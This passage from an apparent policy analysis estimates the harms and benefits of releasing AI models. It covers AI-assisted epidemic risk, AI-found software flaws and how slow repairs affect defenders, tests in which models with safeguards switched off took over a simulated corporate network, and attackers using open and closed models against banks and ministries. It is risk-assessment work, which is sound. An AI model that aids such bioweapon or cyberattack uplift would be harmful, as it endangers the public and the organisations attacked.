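| Estimate | Yearly chance of an epidemic | Added deaths per year, as published or implied | Added deaths at 2.5 million per epidemic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Righetti, both tests passed | 0.15% → 1.05% | 12,000 | 22,500 |
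| Righetti's reviewers | 0.1% → 0.6% | 6,000 | 12,500 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, virology test passed | 0.3% → 1.5% | At least 1,200 | 30,000 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, half of non-experts capable, with safeguards | 0.3% → 0.4% | At least 100 | 2,500 |
| Parry and colleagues, fivefold improvement in a new trial | 0.3% → 0.7% | 400 if each outbreak kills 100,000 | 10,000 |

Except for the row with safeguards, the estimates in the last column are within a factor of three of each other. They describe different AI capabilities and different sets of epidemics, so some of this agreement is luck. Individuals differed much more. In the first survey by Parry and colleagues, a quarter of respondents put the yearly risk at 0.005% or less and another quarter at 1% or more.

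Intent and deaths per epidemic contribute the most uncertainty to Righetti's estimate for STEM graduates. For each, the top of the 90% range is 100 times the bottom. The ratio is 40 for laboratory skill, seven for overcoming practical obstacles, and four for both the number of people and the chance that a release becomes an epidemic. Further trials could narrow the range for skill, but no trial can measure how many people would try to start an epidemic.

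### Rare intent, tacit skill and thin data

Many sceptics doubt that there are enough people with the necessary intent. Most terrorists want attention or political concessions, which they can get more easily with bombs. An infectious disease would also kill their own supporters, and no terrorist has yet caused an epidemic.

Righetti accepts that the motive is extremely rare, but replies that lone attackers have fewer supporters to protect and that a few extremist ideologies welcome mass death. The absence of such an attack so far is also only weak evidence that the risk is low, as it would be for any disaster this rare.

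Historical cases suggest about 0.01 attempts per million STEM graduates a year, and comparison with attempts to assassinate US presidents suggests about 0.1. Some of the forecasters surveyed gave estimates as high as 100. Righetti considers the highest answers unreasonable and settles on 0.03. But public records may miss many plots. For one toxin, they imply about one US case every three years, while some specialists believe the true number is more than ten a year. The public does not know how many of the scientists whom Anthropic blocked in September 2026, if any, meant to cause harm, so those cases don't show how common attempts are.

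Other sceptics emphasise tacit skill, the practical knowledge that people pick up by working beside someone experienced and can't easily get from written instructions. The Active Site trial supports this view, at least for novices using mid-2025 models. Others reply that a model, unlike a textbook, can answer questions during the work, and that future models may use a camera to spot and correct mistakes. The sceptics' argument applies less to trained biologists, who already have much of this skill.

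In late 2024, Peppin, Reuel and colleagues concluded in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* that the evidence did not support the popular fears. They reviewed four studies of AI-assisted planning, three of which involved the same contractor, Gryphon Scientific. The two largest studies compared AI with the internet and found no significant uplift, while one of the others made no such comparison. They also pointed out that information is only an early step towards an attack, and that nobody had studied how better information affects the later steps.

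That was a fair account of the models of the time, and Peppin and colleagues did not claim it would hold for later ones. They asked for analyses of the whole chain from intention to release. Righetti's model is such an analysis, but it has to use judgement for several links where they wanted measurements. Thin data makes the estimate less certain but does not lower it. As with windfall innovations, leaving the harm out of the calculation would value it at zero.

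### From a trial result to a release decision

Righetti's estimates do not directly give the marginal risk of releasing a particular model today, because the comparison group in the scenario still uses AI models from 2023. The scenario also assumes no safeguards, so the estimates suit a decision to publish weights better than a decision to loosen a filter.

Suppose a trial found that 11% of STEM graduates could make a virus with the new model and 9% with the best existing one. The calculation, using Righetti's other inputs for a world with AI help, would be:

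1. Two per cent of 20 million graduates is 400,000 people, of whom 26%, or 104,000, would also overcome the practical obstacles.
2. If 0.06 per million of them try each year, there are 6.2 more successful releases per 1,000 years.
3. One release in five becomes an epidemic, which adds 0.125 percentage points to the yearly chance.
4. At 2.5 million deaths per epidemic, that is about 3,100 expected deaths a year, or $44 billion at the official value.
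5. If a rival would publish an equivalent model in eight months anyway, the release adds about 2,100 deaths in total, or $30 billion.

This leaves out any help the model gives to PhDs or to people without a STEM degree, so the full figure would be higher. The estimate also starts from a difference that is very hard to measure, between 9% and 11%. A trial would need about 7,000 participants to have an 80% chance of detecting it, more than 40 times as many as Active Site recruited. A trial of Active Site's size would most likely find no significant difference, even if the release added $44 billion a year in expected harm.

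## Software security, where attackers and defenders use the same capability

In software security, attackers and defenders begin with the same task, finding a flaw in a program. In biology, by contrast, vaccine research and weapon-making are different projects, even when they share laboratory steps. Finding a software flaw is beneficial if the program's makers fix it and users install the fix before anyone exploits it, and harmful if attackers exploit it first. A model that is good at finding flaws makes both outcomes more likely, so its net effect depends on whether defenders or attackers act faster.

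### How slow repairs turn a gain into a loss

Suppose a developer gives everyone, including attackers, a model that finds N dangerous flaws a year in a widely used program. Defenders learn of each flaw on day 0, and their fix reaches a share s of all systems on day R and never reaches the rest. Attackers have a working attack on day A and use it for m days. They cause v dollars of damage a day if every system is vulnerable, and proportionally less if some have the fix.

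With the model, attackers exploit a share q of the flaws. Without it, defenders would have found none of them, and attackers would eventually have exploited a smaller share p, with no fix available. The net effect of a year's discoveries is

ΔW = N × v × {p × m − q × [x + (1 − s) × (m − x)]}

where x is the number of days between the attack and the fix, R − A. It is zero if the fix comes first, and at most m. The first term inside the braces represents the damage that the fixes prevent, and the second represents the damage by attackers who have the model.

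In an invented example, the model finds 100 flaws a year. Attackers exploit 10 of them with the model and would have exploited 2 without it. An attack lasts 50 days and causes $2 million of damage a day when every system is vulnerable.

| | Fix arrives | Systems updated | Attack starts | Damage prevented | Damage caused | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | Day 20 | 90% | Day 30 | $200 million | $100 million | +$100 million |
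| Slower repair | Day 40 | 90% | Day 30 | $200 million | $280 million | −$80 million |
| Fewer updates | Day 20 | 75% | Day 30 | $200 million | $250 million | −$50 million |
| Slower repair, slower attackers | Day 40 | 90% | Day 60 | $200 million | $100 million | +$100 million |

The first two rows differ only by 20 days of repair time. With these numbers, the gain becomes a loss once the fix takes longer than about 36 days.

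The discovery rate N multiplies the whole expression, so on its own it changes the size of the effect but not the sign. But programmers can only fix a limited number of flaws a year. If they can fix 100 and the model finds 300, a queue builds up and the average repair takes longer, which can turn a gain into a loss.

A developer that gives the model only to defenders delays the attack, as in the last row, until attackers get an equivalent model from someone else. The delay is useful only if defenders can finish their repairs by then.

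### SaferAI's models of nine attacks

The most detailed estimates so far cover only the attackers' side. In December 2025 the research organisation SaferAI published models of nine kinds of cyberattack. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, start with amateurs who send fraudulent emails and end with espionage by the most capable states. The other scenarios are data theft, the sale of stolen logins, attacks that overload websites, ransomware against small and large firms, and sabotage of small and large infrastructure. (Ransomware locks a victim's files until the victim pays.) Each model multiplies four factors:

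yearly damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

For each scenario, the team first used crime statistics, industry surveys and expert review to estimate these factors for a world where attackers get no useful help from AI. It divided each attack into steps, such as getting into a network and moving through it, and assumed that an attacker must succeed at every step.

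Experts then estimated how each factor would change if AI could solve test problems of a given difficulty. The problems came from two benchmarks, one of hacking puzzles and the other of real flaws for which companies had paid rewards. The experts gave a best guess and a plausible range for each factor, discussed their answers, and revised them. A computer then drew a value for each factor from these ranges and multiplied the values together. It repeated this 100,000 times to produce a distribution of average yearly damage.

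Human experts provided estimates for only one scenario, ransomware against small firms. The team approached 43 specialists, and nine agreed to take part. For the other eight scenarios, the team prompted a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to give estimates as five different imaginary experts.

Average damage was higher with the best AI of late 2025 than without AI in seven of the nine scenarios, and lower in the other two, espionage and ransomware against large firms. Amateur email fraud had the largest relative increase. The simulated experts predicted that AI tools would hinder skilled attackers. They also often gave narrower ranges than the baseline, which removed some of the very high values and so lowered the average. The two decreases may therefore be partly a product of the method, and they are poor evidence that AI makes these attacks less harmful.

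The published tables allow a rough calculation of the change in damage for the small-firm ransomware scenario. The figures below are the most likely values, and the with-AI values come from the simulated experts.

| | Without AI | Best AI of late 2025 | AI that solves the hardest test problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 10 | 12 | 18 |
| Attempts per group per year | 200 | 215 | 250 |
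| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 6.4% | 11% | 14% |
| Damage per success | $815,000 | $914,000 | $947,000 |
| Yearly damage | $104 million | About $260 million | About $600 million |

Each factor less than triples, but together they increase the damage nearly sixfold. The simulation gives 90% ranges of $9 million to $1.7 billion for the AI of late 2025, and $30 million to $2.9 billion for the more capable AI. If the results are roughly lognormal, the averages are about $450 million and $780 million. As with Righetti's epidemics, multiplying typical values underestimates the average.

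The human experts predicted much larger increases for this scenario than the simulated experts did, in some cases more than ten times as large. The simulated experts gave similar probabilities, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. The estimates for the other eight scenarios may therefore understate the damage.

Murray and colleagues write that they "do not recommend making use of the exact numbers for decision-making". They consider the results more useful for comparing risks and for showing experts where they disagree. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) add in a companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, that numbers are easier to check later. If a model predicts a tenfold increase in damage and recorded losses barely change, its makers know they have to revise it.

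An analyst would need to adjust the figures in several ways before using them for a release decision. They compare AI with no AI instead of with the models attackers already have, and, like Righetti's estimates, they assume that no safeguards stop attackers. They also hold defences constant, so they help estimate q and v in the formula above but leave out the damage that fixes prevent. The best AI of late 2025 was also much weaker than the models defenders began using a few months later.

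### Project Glasswing and the repair backlog

Anthropic has tried giving such a model to defenders first. On 7 April 2026 it announced that it would not release Mythos Preview to the public, but would let about 50 organisations use it to look for flaws in important software. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the partners included Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and the company committed up to $100 million in free use of the model and $4 million in donations. *Project Glasswing* also puts the worldwide cost of cybercrime at perhaps $500 billion a year. If so, a lasting 1% change in either direction is worth $5 billion a year.

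By June the partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws, and Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. It estimated that a major attack on most of these partners could affect more than 100 million people.

Most of the 10,000 flaws are in the partners' own software, and outsiders can't check how many the partners have fixed. The company's update of 22 May, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), reports, for example, that Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview. That is more than ten times as many as Mozilla had found in an earlier version with Opus 4.6, a public model. This is some evidence of what the restricted model adds, although the two versions may have had different numbers of flaws, and Mozilla may have searched harder the second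 time.

Public counts of reports and fixes are available for open-source software, whose code anyone can read and which volunteers often maintain. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Project Glasswing* (2026) gives the counts for May, and Anthropic's public dashboard (2026) has the latest figures.

| Open-source flaws | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by Claude models | 23,019 | 37,966 |
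| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Fixed | 97 | 629 |
| Reported but not fixed | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of reported flaws that maintainers have fixed rose from 6% to 12%, but the backlog tripled. Over these 164 days, maintainers received about 21 reports a day and fixed about three. At that rate, they would need almost four years to clear the backlog even if no new reports arrived. Some reports are duplicates or false alarms, so the real backlog is smaller. A fix also protects nobody until users install it, and the dashboard does not track installation.

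Anthropic agrees that repair is the bottleneck. In May it said that serious flaws took two weeks to fix on average. That average probably covers only flaws already fixed, which would make it too low. Some maintainers asked the company to send reports more slowly. Anthropic has since offered a further $35 million in credits for open-source security (*Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*). The credits can help people write fixes, but someone still has to check the fixes.

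An unfixed flaw known only to the software's maintainer is no more dangerous than before, unless details leak or attackers find it too. But under the industry's usual rules, which Anthropic follows, the finder publishes a flaw about 90 days after discovery, or around 45 days after a fix. The deadline pressures slow maintainers, but publication helps attackers if the flaw is still unfixed.

### What the critics count

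VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) gives a much lower count of 217 fixes, only 15 more than in September. VulnCheck, which sells data on software flaws, took this number from the public ledger that accompanies Anthropic's dashboard. According to Cornelißen's comparison in *Glasswing* (2026), the 217 are entries with the status "fixed", while the 629 include every reported flaw for which maintainers have released a fix, even if they never replied to the report. The higher figure is therefore the better estimate, though it still leaves out any flaws the partners have fixed in their own products.

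VulnCheck also identified 442 publicly catalogued flaws that Anthropic had found, and knew of attackers exploiting only two of them. VulnCheck takes this as a sign that the flaws were less dangerous than Anthropic had suggested. But exploitation would also be rare if the flaws were dangerous and defenders fixed them in time. The value of a fix depends on whether attackers would otherwise have found and used the flaw, which we can't determine by counting flaws or fixes.

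By a rough calculation, the fixes prevented about three attacks, if attackers would have exploited the 629 fixed flaws at the same rate of 2 in 442. Each attack would have had to cause about $35 million in losses for the fixes to cover the $104 million that Anthropic committed. The true rate could be much higher, because early fixes keep the observed rate low, or it could be lower if other researchers would soon have found the same flaws.

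False alarms also delay repairs, because they take up time that maintainers could use to fix real flaws. Outside security firms confirmed 94.2% of the flaws they reviewed, but they had reviewed only about a sixth of the total. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, reports a higher rate of false alarms at curl, a widely used tool for transferring data. Its maintainer, Daniel Stenberg, examined 34 of the 45 reports he had received from Anthropic and found that 19 were not security flaws and six were minor. His sample is small and comes from a single project.

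The security specialist Bruce Schneier questions whether the restricted model, Mythos, is special. *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, an essay he wrote with David Lie, points out that the security company Aisle reproduced many of Anthropic's published examples with smaller, public models. After the May update, Schneier wrote in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that it is simply untrue that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws, and complained that Anthropic withheld the details needed to check its claims. Mozilla's results with Firefox suggest that Mythos is better, although they are not a controlled comparison.

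If Schneier is right, keeping Mythos from the public prevents little harm, because attackers can already use something similar, but it also does little to hinder defenders. Anthropic's figures show that public models can do much of the defensive work. Companies using Opus 4.7 fixed more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks, more than three times as many as open-source maintainers have fixed since the project began. Anthropic says the difference is mainly because these companies were fixing their own code. For such companies, the number of programmers available to fix flaws may matter more than access to the best model.

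Schneier and Lie also object that a private company decides whose software gets protection first. The first partners were mostly makers of widely used software, on which AI models also perform best. Hospitals and factories use more unusual software, and an attacker who knows it well could direct a capable model at flaws that Anthropic's partners would never look for. Schneier and Lie recommend also giving specialists in these fields access, under controlled conditions. In the formula, a head start for large software companies brings no benefit to systems whose makers have no access.

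### The PHP flaws of October 2026

In October 2026, two flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs about 70% of websites, illustrated such a race. Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security*, explains that the flaws were more than ten years old, and that researchers noticed the underlying bugs in 2024 but nobody fixed them because they did not seem exploitable. Earlier in 2026, a team at the security company Calif used AI to show that attackers could exploit them, and told the PHP Foundation.

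The foundation released emergency fixes on 21 October, but details had leaked before then. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) dates the first attempted attacks to 17 October, four days before the fixes. Attempts became widespread soon after the fixes came out. According to Censys' *PHP2Shell Exposure Tracker*, versions 8.1 and older get no official fix, and many servers still run outdated versions. In the formula, x was four days and s was well below 100%.

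Even so, little damage had come to light by the end of the month. Kovacs (2026) reported on 23 October, in *Mirai Botnet Operators Join PHP2Shell Attacks as ASLR Bypass Exploits Emerge*, that criminals who control large networks of hijacked devices had joined the attacks, but that nobody had confirmed a successful break-in. A few days later, attacks had succeeded against decoy servers that a researcher had deliberately left vulnerable, but there were still no reports of mass attacks, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*. Some victims may not have noticed a break-in yet or may have kept quiet about it.

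Defending against PHP2Shell also took work and disrupted services. *PHP2Shell explained* (Kerner, 2026) describes hurried updates around the world, and TechTarget's later *PHP2Shell postmortem* reports that the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites as a precaution. If a million organisations each spent two hours on the update, at $80 an hour, the work cost $160 million. Counting only successful attacks would put the cost of the episode near zero.

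Part of this cost would probably have arisen anyway, because someone else with a capable model could have found the same flaws. Attackers might then have had weeks with no fix available. The discovery helped prevent that, so the analyst should count its benefit as well as the cost of the rush. The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* reports that the researchers used models from OpenAI and Google, so Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos Preview could not have prevented the episode.

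### Test networks without defenders

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models, measures attackers' abilities more directly by building simulated company networks and checking whether a model can break in and take control. In May, Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated attacks from start to finish.

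The institute has since built a harder network, with stronger protections and no deliberately planted way in. On 1 December it reported, in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*, that these two OpenAI models had taken over the network without human help in every completed run. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had never succeeded. Runs with GPT-6.2 Astra cost a median of $168. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards, no defenders were active on the network, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than intended.

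Of SaferAI's four factors, the test provides the most evidence about the chance of success. It shows that the two models can carry out a long attack on a well-protected network when nobody responds, and that the cost of running the models will deter few attackers. Even if only one attempt in 100 succeeded, each success would cost $16,800 in model use. That is about a tenth of the average ransom of $165,000 in SaferAI's small-firm scenario, an average that includes victims who refuse to pay. The low cost could lead criminals to make more attempts, although they also have to consider the risk of arrest.

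The test does not show how often attacks would succeed against a company whose staff watch for intruders. Suppose an attack takes ten steps, and defenders have the same chance of stopping the attacker at each one. The attack succeeds 60% of the time if that chance is 5%, but only 11% of the time if it is 20%. On an undefended network, the same attack would succeed 100% of the time in both cases. The extra access from the setup error may also have made the attack easier, but the institute would have to repeat the test without that access to find out how much.

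The test also cannot measure how many people would attempt such an attack, or how much each successful attack would harm the victim. The harm could range from a few days of cleanup to a long hospital shutdown.

Defenders can run the same test for the same price. If 100,000 companies each had GPT-6.2 Astra attack a copy of their own network once, the runs would cost about $17 million in total. The companies would then know where their networks were weak, but would still have to fix the weaknesses before attackers got in.

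## What open-weight releases have shown so far

Open-weight releases are the closest thing to observed unlocking, because each one permanently lifted most restrictions on a model. Analysts can study them to learn what people actually do with a capability, whereas tests on simulated networks show what a model can do to undefended computers.

Past open-weight releases are an imperfect guide to more dangerous models, because developers chose which models to publish. OpenAI released gpt-oss after concluding that it added little risk, while Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview. If developers mostly publish models they consider safe, past releases will understate the harm from publishing a model its developer considers dangerous. They may also understate the benefits, since withheld models are often the most capable.

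### What users have saved

*The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (Nagle and Yue, 2025) studied OpenRouter, a service through which software developers buy access to hundreds of models. Sellers charge by the token, which is a word or part of a word. From May to September 2025, open models handled about 21% of the tokens on OpenRouter but earned 4% of the revenue. That summer, open models cost an average of $0.23 per million tokens, compared with $1.86 for closed models, and their scores on a test of graduate-level science questions were about 90% as high.

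Competition explains much of the price difference. Any company with enough computers can host an open model, and 16 companies on OpenRouter offered DeepSeek-V3. Only OpenAI and its partner Microsoft offered GPT-5.

Nagle and Yue then calculated what customers could have saved by switching to open models. For each closed model in each week, they looked for an open model that was cheaper and scored higher on a benchmark. If one existed, they assumed all of the closed model's use moved to it. In the middle estimate, spending fell by about 71%, which would have saved $24.8 billion in 2025 in a world market of $35.1 billion.

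Customers did not save the $24.8 billion, so it is a poor measure of what past releases achieved. The more useful figure comes from assuming that open models disappear and their users move to the cheapest closed model that is at least as good. Those users would have paid $350 million to $1.23 billion more. Many of them would have lost little, because they could have switched to a cheap closed model.

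Even the savings that customers do make are partly transfers from developers. Suppose a closed model's developer spends $0.60 to process a million tokens and a rival spends $0.20 with an open model (both costs are invented). At the average prices above, a customer who switches saves $1.63. The closed developer loses $1.26 in profit and the rival gains $0.03, so society gains $0.40, the difference in processing costs. At that ratio, savings of $24.8 billion would amount to a net gain of about $6 billion. This calculation omits the gain from people using AI for tasks that were not worth the old price.

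Some of the potential savings may not exist. Customers may prefer a closed model because it is more reliable, they trust its maker, or switching takes work. Nagle and Yue found that open models received 63% to 88% less use than closed models with similar prices and test scores. They describe this as a correlation and do not claim that openness causes the lower use.

The lower figure of $350 million to $1.23 billion may understate the savings because it assumes that closed models would cost the same without open competitors. If their prices were 10% higher, customers would have paid another $3.4 billion, although most of that would have been profit for the developers. The calculation also leaves out people who run open models on their own computers or adapt them for special purposes. But Nagle told MIT Sloan that OpenRouter attracts people who are more willing to use open models, so the figure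 may overstate savings among customers who buy access elsewhere.

These numbers are also becoming outdated. Tunguz's *The Thriving Ecosystem of Open Models* reports a later snapshot of OpenRouter in which open models handled 69.1% of the tokens. If savings rose in proportion to that share, they would now be roughly $1.2 billion to $4.1 billion a year in a market of the same size. This estimate is very rough because a snapshot from a site designed for switching between models may not represent the wider market.

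### Adoption that spending figures miss

In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on China published a joint investigation of how US companies use Chinese open-weight models. The committees' Republican chairmen consider this use a security risk, but their findings are also some of the best evidence of its benefits. Companies told the committees that they chose these models because they are cheap, easy to adapt and nearly as good as the leading American ones.

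IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports figures from Airbnb and DoorDash. Airbnb runs its own versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States. They help with about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and summarise about 250,000 support cases and calls. DoorDash, a food delivery company, has deployed 25 families of Chinese models that each cost at least $5,000 to run. Neither company has paid a Chinese developer, so this use would not appear in sales figures.

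Counts of adapted models show how widely people experiment. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites more than 150,000 published models that people had made from Qwen by August 2026. The counts are a poor measure of value, because one model might help thousands of doctors while another might have no users. *Competing for the Future of AI* (Jamison and Yu, 2026) found that the number of developers building on each open model in a given month was similarly uneven, with an average of 23, a median of eight and a maximum of 534.

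Open weights also allow research that hosted models do not. Scientists can examine a model's internal workings, repeat an experiment on the same version years later, and process medical records without sending them to another company. Nobody has reliably estimated the value of this research. Özcan and colleagues found few studies of the economic effects of advanced open-weight models and turned to related fields for comparison. They cite an estimate that open science adds €65 billion to €95 billion a year to the European Union's economy, but that figure covers shared data and publications of every kind, so it is not an estimate for open AI models.

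The House chairmen also warn that Chinese models could be hard to replace once adopted. They compare the models with telecommunications equipment from Huawei and ZTE, which spread through US networks because it was cheap. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it. DoorDash estimated that replacing one Chinese model embedded in a larger system could take six months.

An analyst should weight this cost by the chance that companies will have to switch. If Chinese developers stopped publishing weights, Airbnb could keep running the versions it already has and would miss only the improvements in later ones. It would bear the full cost of replacement if someone found a security flaw in the models or the US government banned them.

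### Why companies give models away

The benefits will continue only if developers keep publishing good models. Jamison and Yu studied developers' incentives to do so, using data on 95 open models from Meta, Mistral, DeepSeek, Alibaba and OpenAI. In their economic model, a company first decides how open to make its AI model, and other developers then choose which AI model to build on. Greater openness attracts more developers but gives competitors more to copy. The company also improves its next version using what it learns from outsiders' work.

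By one estimate, the immediate benefits to the company cover less than half the cost of openness, and the rest of the incentive comes from the expected improvement in later models. On a quality scale from 0 to 1, another 100 outside developers are associated with an increase of 0.05 in the next version's score.

That result depends on costs that Jamison and Yu did not observe. They chose cost figures that would make the companies' actual decisions sensible, then calculated the future benefit those decisions implied. A company might have other reasons to accept a loss. The House chairmen say state investment funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidised computing help leading Chinese developers sustain their losses.

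Jamison and Yu also find that openness attracts fewer additional developers as models get better. Their equation implies that greater openness reduces adoption above a quality score of about 0.43, perhaps because few people can run such large models themselves. Companies with the best models may therefore stop releasing their weights. Meta released the weights of its Llama models for years, but in April 2026 it introduced Muse Spark without downloadable weights, as Xu and colleagues note.

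Government rules requiring companies to be more open might do more harm than good. In the theoretical model of Xu and colleagues, a developer may charge a low price today to keep customers who will be profitable later. If full openness makes it easy for those customers to leave, the developer has less reason to keep its price low. Customers may then use the AI less, and the total loss can exceed what they gain from easier switching.

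Some of the savings may also have come at other companies' expense. Artzi argues in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions* that if Chinese developers trained their models on the outputs of American ones, they avoided costs that the closed developers had to pay. Customers still benefit from the cheaper models. But if closed developers can no longer recover the cost of research, they may do less of it, and the analyst would have to subtract the value of the lost discoveries.

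### Harms on record

Kapoor and colleagues found that sexual images of real people are among the clearest harms linked to open weights. The OECD's *AI openness* lists intimate images made without consent among the malicious uses of open-weight models, but does not estimate how many exist.

A count of images would still need adjusting, because people also make them with other tools. The Telegram bot that Kapoor and colleagues described used older techniques, and hosted AI services can also produce such images when their filters fail. An analyst would need to know which tool made each image and whether the person who made it would otherwise have used a different one. Hotline reports can reveal trends but miss images that people make and keep on their own computers.

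Fraud is harder to trace to a model because the victim of a fraudulent email sees only the text, and investigators rarely recover the software that wrote it. SaferAI predicts a large relative increase in amateur email fraud, but that prediction doesn't measure how much fraud open models have already caused.

The best recent evidence on cybercrime comes from South Korea. In *AI-driven cyberattacks hit 16 financial firms, expose 100,000 records*, Park (2026) reports on a series of breaches in autumn 2026 that affected four large banks and 12 other financial firms. The stolen records included names, contact details and national identity numbers, but regulators found no evidence that account or card numbers had leaked.

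The security company CrowdStrike investigated an unknown attacker that targeted South Korea's financial sector with ARTEX, a Chinese tool that uses AI to look for ways into computer networks (*Unknown Threat Actor Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Target South Korean Finance*, 2026). According to Lee's *Korea intensifies efforts to track hackers behind bank cyberattacks* (2026), the attacker ran ARTEX mainly with DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash model. The attacker also used the open-weight GLM-5.3 and the closed model Grok 4.6 within Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool.

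This mixture makes it hard to tell how much of the harm came from open weights. DeepSeek publishes weights but also sells access to models on its own servers, and Lee does not report which the attacker used. Regulators had also found security deficiencies, such as missing updates, at 130 of the 555 financial firms they reviewed, and a skilled attacker might have broken into some of those 130 without AI.

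Suppose the breaches cost the people in those 100,000 records an average of $100 each, or $10 million in total. If there was a 70% chance that the attacker would have done equally well with closed models or older tools, the expected harm from open weights was $3 million. Both the $100 and the 70% are invented, but any estimate needs some probability that the attacker would have done as well without open weights.

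Indirect costs could be larger. *Banks race to ramp up AI defenses as deposits fall after cyberattacks* (Park, 2026) reports that demand deposits at the five largest lenders fell by about 20 trillion won, or 3%, in the 11 days after 30 September. The social cost is the time depositors spent moving their money, any disruption to lending and the banks' extra spending on security. It does not include the 20 trillion won itself, which depositors still have. Some of the withdrawals may also have been unrelated to the attacks.

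A second campaign spied on governments. CrowdStrike's *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026) describes a China-linked group that used ARTEX with DeepSeek and another commercial model. Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says China-Linked Group Used ARTEX AI Agents and DeepSeek* (2026) counts more than 200 targets. The group gained deep access to the foreign ministries of two Latin American countries and also compromised a Middle Eastern interior ministry. These are CrowdStrike's findings, and Bot Mutiny knew of no victim or government that had confirmed them.

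The table compares these cases with others, including one in which the users had only a hosted model.

| Case | What is on record | Connection to open weights |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual images | People tune image models to depict particular victims | Strong, although other tools can produce such images |
| South Korean financial firms | 16 firms, about 100,000 records | Partial, because the attacker used open and closed models |
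| Vapor Panda | More than 200 targets, at least three ministries breached | Unclear, because DeepSeek's models are available both ways |
| Chinese military use of Meta's models | Alleged use despite a ban in the licence | Strong if true, but no estimate of harm |
| Scientists whom Anthropic blocked in 2026 | Five cases, no known weapon | None, because they used Claude |

Such cases cannot show whether people misuse open models more often than closed ones. Anthropic can search its records and publish what it finds, but nobody keeps similar records for a model on a private computer. CrowdStrike learned what it did about Vapor Panda partly because the group's control server sometimes exposed its files and transcripts. In the South Korean case, the attacker asked Claude Code to help write a résumé, which gave investigators a possible age and location, though these details may be false. A more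 careful attacker would have left less evidence and might never have appeared in the table.

### Designs that could separate cause from coincidence

Even a complete record of misuse would not show how much of it open weights caused. Hacking might increase after a release because the released model helps attackers, because closed models improved in the same months, or because criminals found a new flaw in widely used software. Without the release, many attackers would have used other tools. Benefits are hard to attribute too, since a company that adopts an open model may also be improving its business in other ways.

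Analysts can use the delay between closed and open models to help separate the effects of open weights from those of hosted access. Suppose a closed model makes a task possible in January and an open model matches it in May. If the related harm rises in January, hosted access was probably enough for the people causing it. If it rises only in May, the weights are a more likely cause. Analysts could measure benefits the same way by studying hospitals that are not allowed to send patient records to outside companies. These hospitals would gain little in January and more in May.

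An analyst also needs a comparison group to account for general trends. Suppose that monthly reports of a crime that the open model makes easier rise from 1,000 to 1,600 after the release, while reports of a similar crime that the model does not help with rise by 30%, from 500 to 650. If the first crime would also have grown by 30% without the release, there would have been 1,300 reports, so the estimated effect of the release is 300 extra reports a month. A before-and-after comparison would have given an estimate of 600.

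Languages could provide such groups. If a new open model is the first to write convincing Korean but is no better than earlier ones in German, fraud should rise faster in Korean. Choosing languages that closed models already write well would help isolate the effect of open access. Researchers could also compare tasks. A model that has become much better at attacking websites but no better at attacking industrial equipment should affect website attacks more than industrial ones.

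These comparisons all assume that the groups would have followed similar trends without the release. The analyst can check whether their trends were similar before the release, but cannot rule out that something else made them diverge afterwards. Criminals may also switch from crimes in the second group to crimes in the first, which would make the effect look too large.

Release dates must also be unrelated to the outcome. Jamison and Yu argue that companies decide how open to be long before they can know about short-term changes in demand, and that releasing weights is irreversible. The first point is debatable, since a company can train a model for months and wait until the final week to decide whether to publish it. It is more convincing for harm than for adoption, because a company is unlikely to time a release around the number of frauds that month.

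These methods work best for frequent harms. If incidents average 100 a month, comparing the year before a release with the year after would have a good chance of detecting a rise of about 11%. If they average five a month, the rise would have to be about 50%. The comparison can't be made for an event that has never happened.

### What three quiet years prove

No known mass-casualty attack has resulted from an open-weight model, although capable ones have been widely available for about three years. The calculation shows that this is only weak evidence of safety, though supporters of openness sometimes treat it as reassuring.

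If the yearly probability of such an attack is p, and the years are independent, the chance of three quiet years is (1 − p)³. The highest probability compatible with the record at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/3) ≈ 0.63

An annual risk of 63% would therefore still be compatible with what has happened. Nobody thinks the risk is that high, but the reasons for thinking it is lower must come from something other than the three quiet years.

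The record also barely helps to choose between realistic estimates, such as the yearly epidemic risks of 0.3% and 1.5% from the Forecasting Research Institute's survey. The chance of three years without an epidemic is 99.1% at the lower risk and 95.6% at the higher one. The ratio of the second to the first is 0.964, so the odds in favour of the higher risk fall by about 4%. Someone who had considered the two estimates equally likely would now give the higher one a 49% probability.

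| Years without an attack | Highest yearly risk compatible at 95% | Fall in the odds of 1.5% against 0.3% |
|---|---|---|
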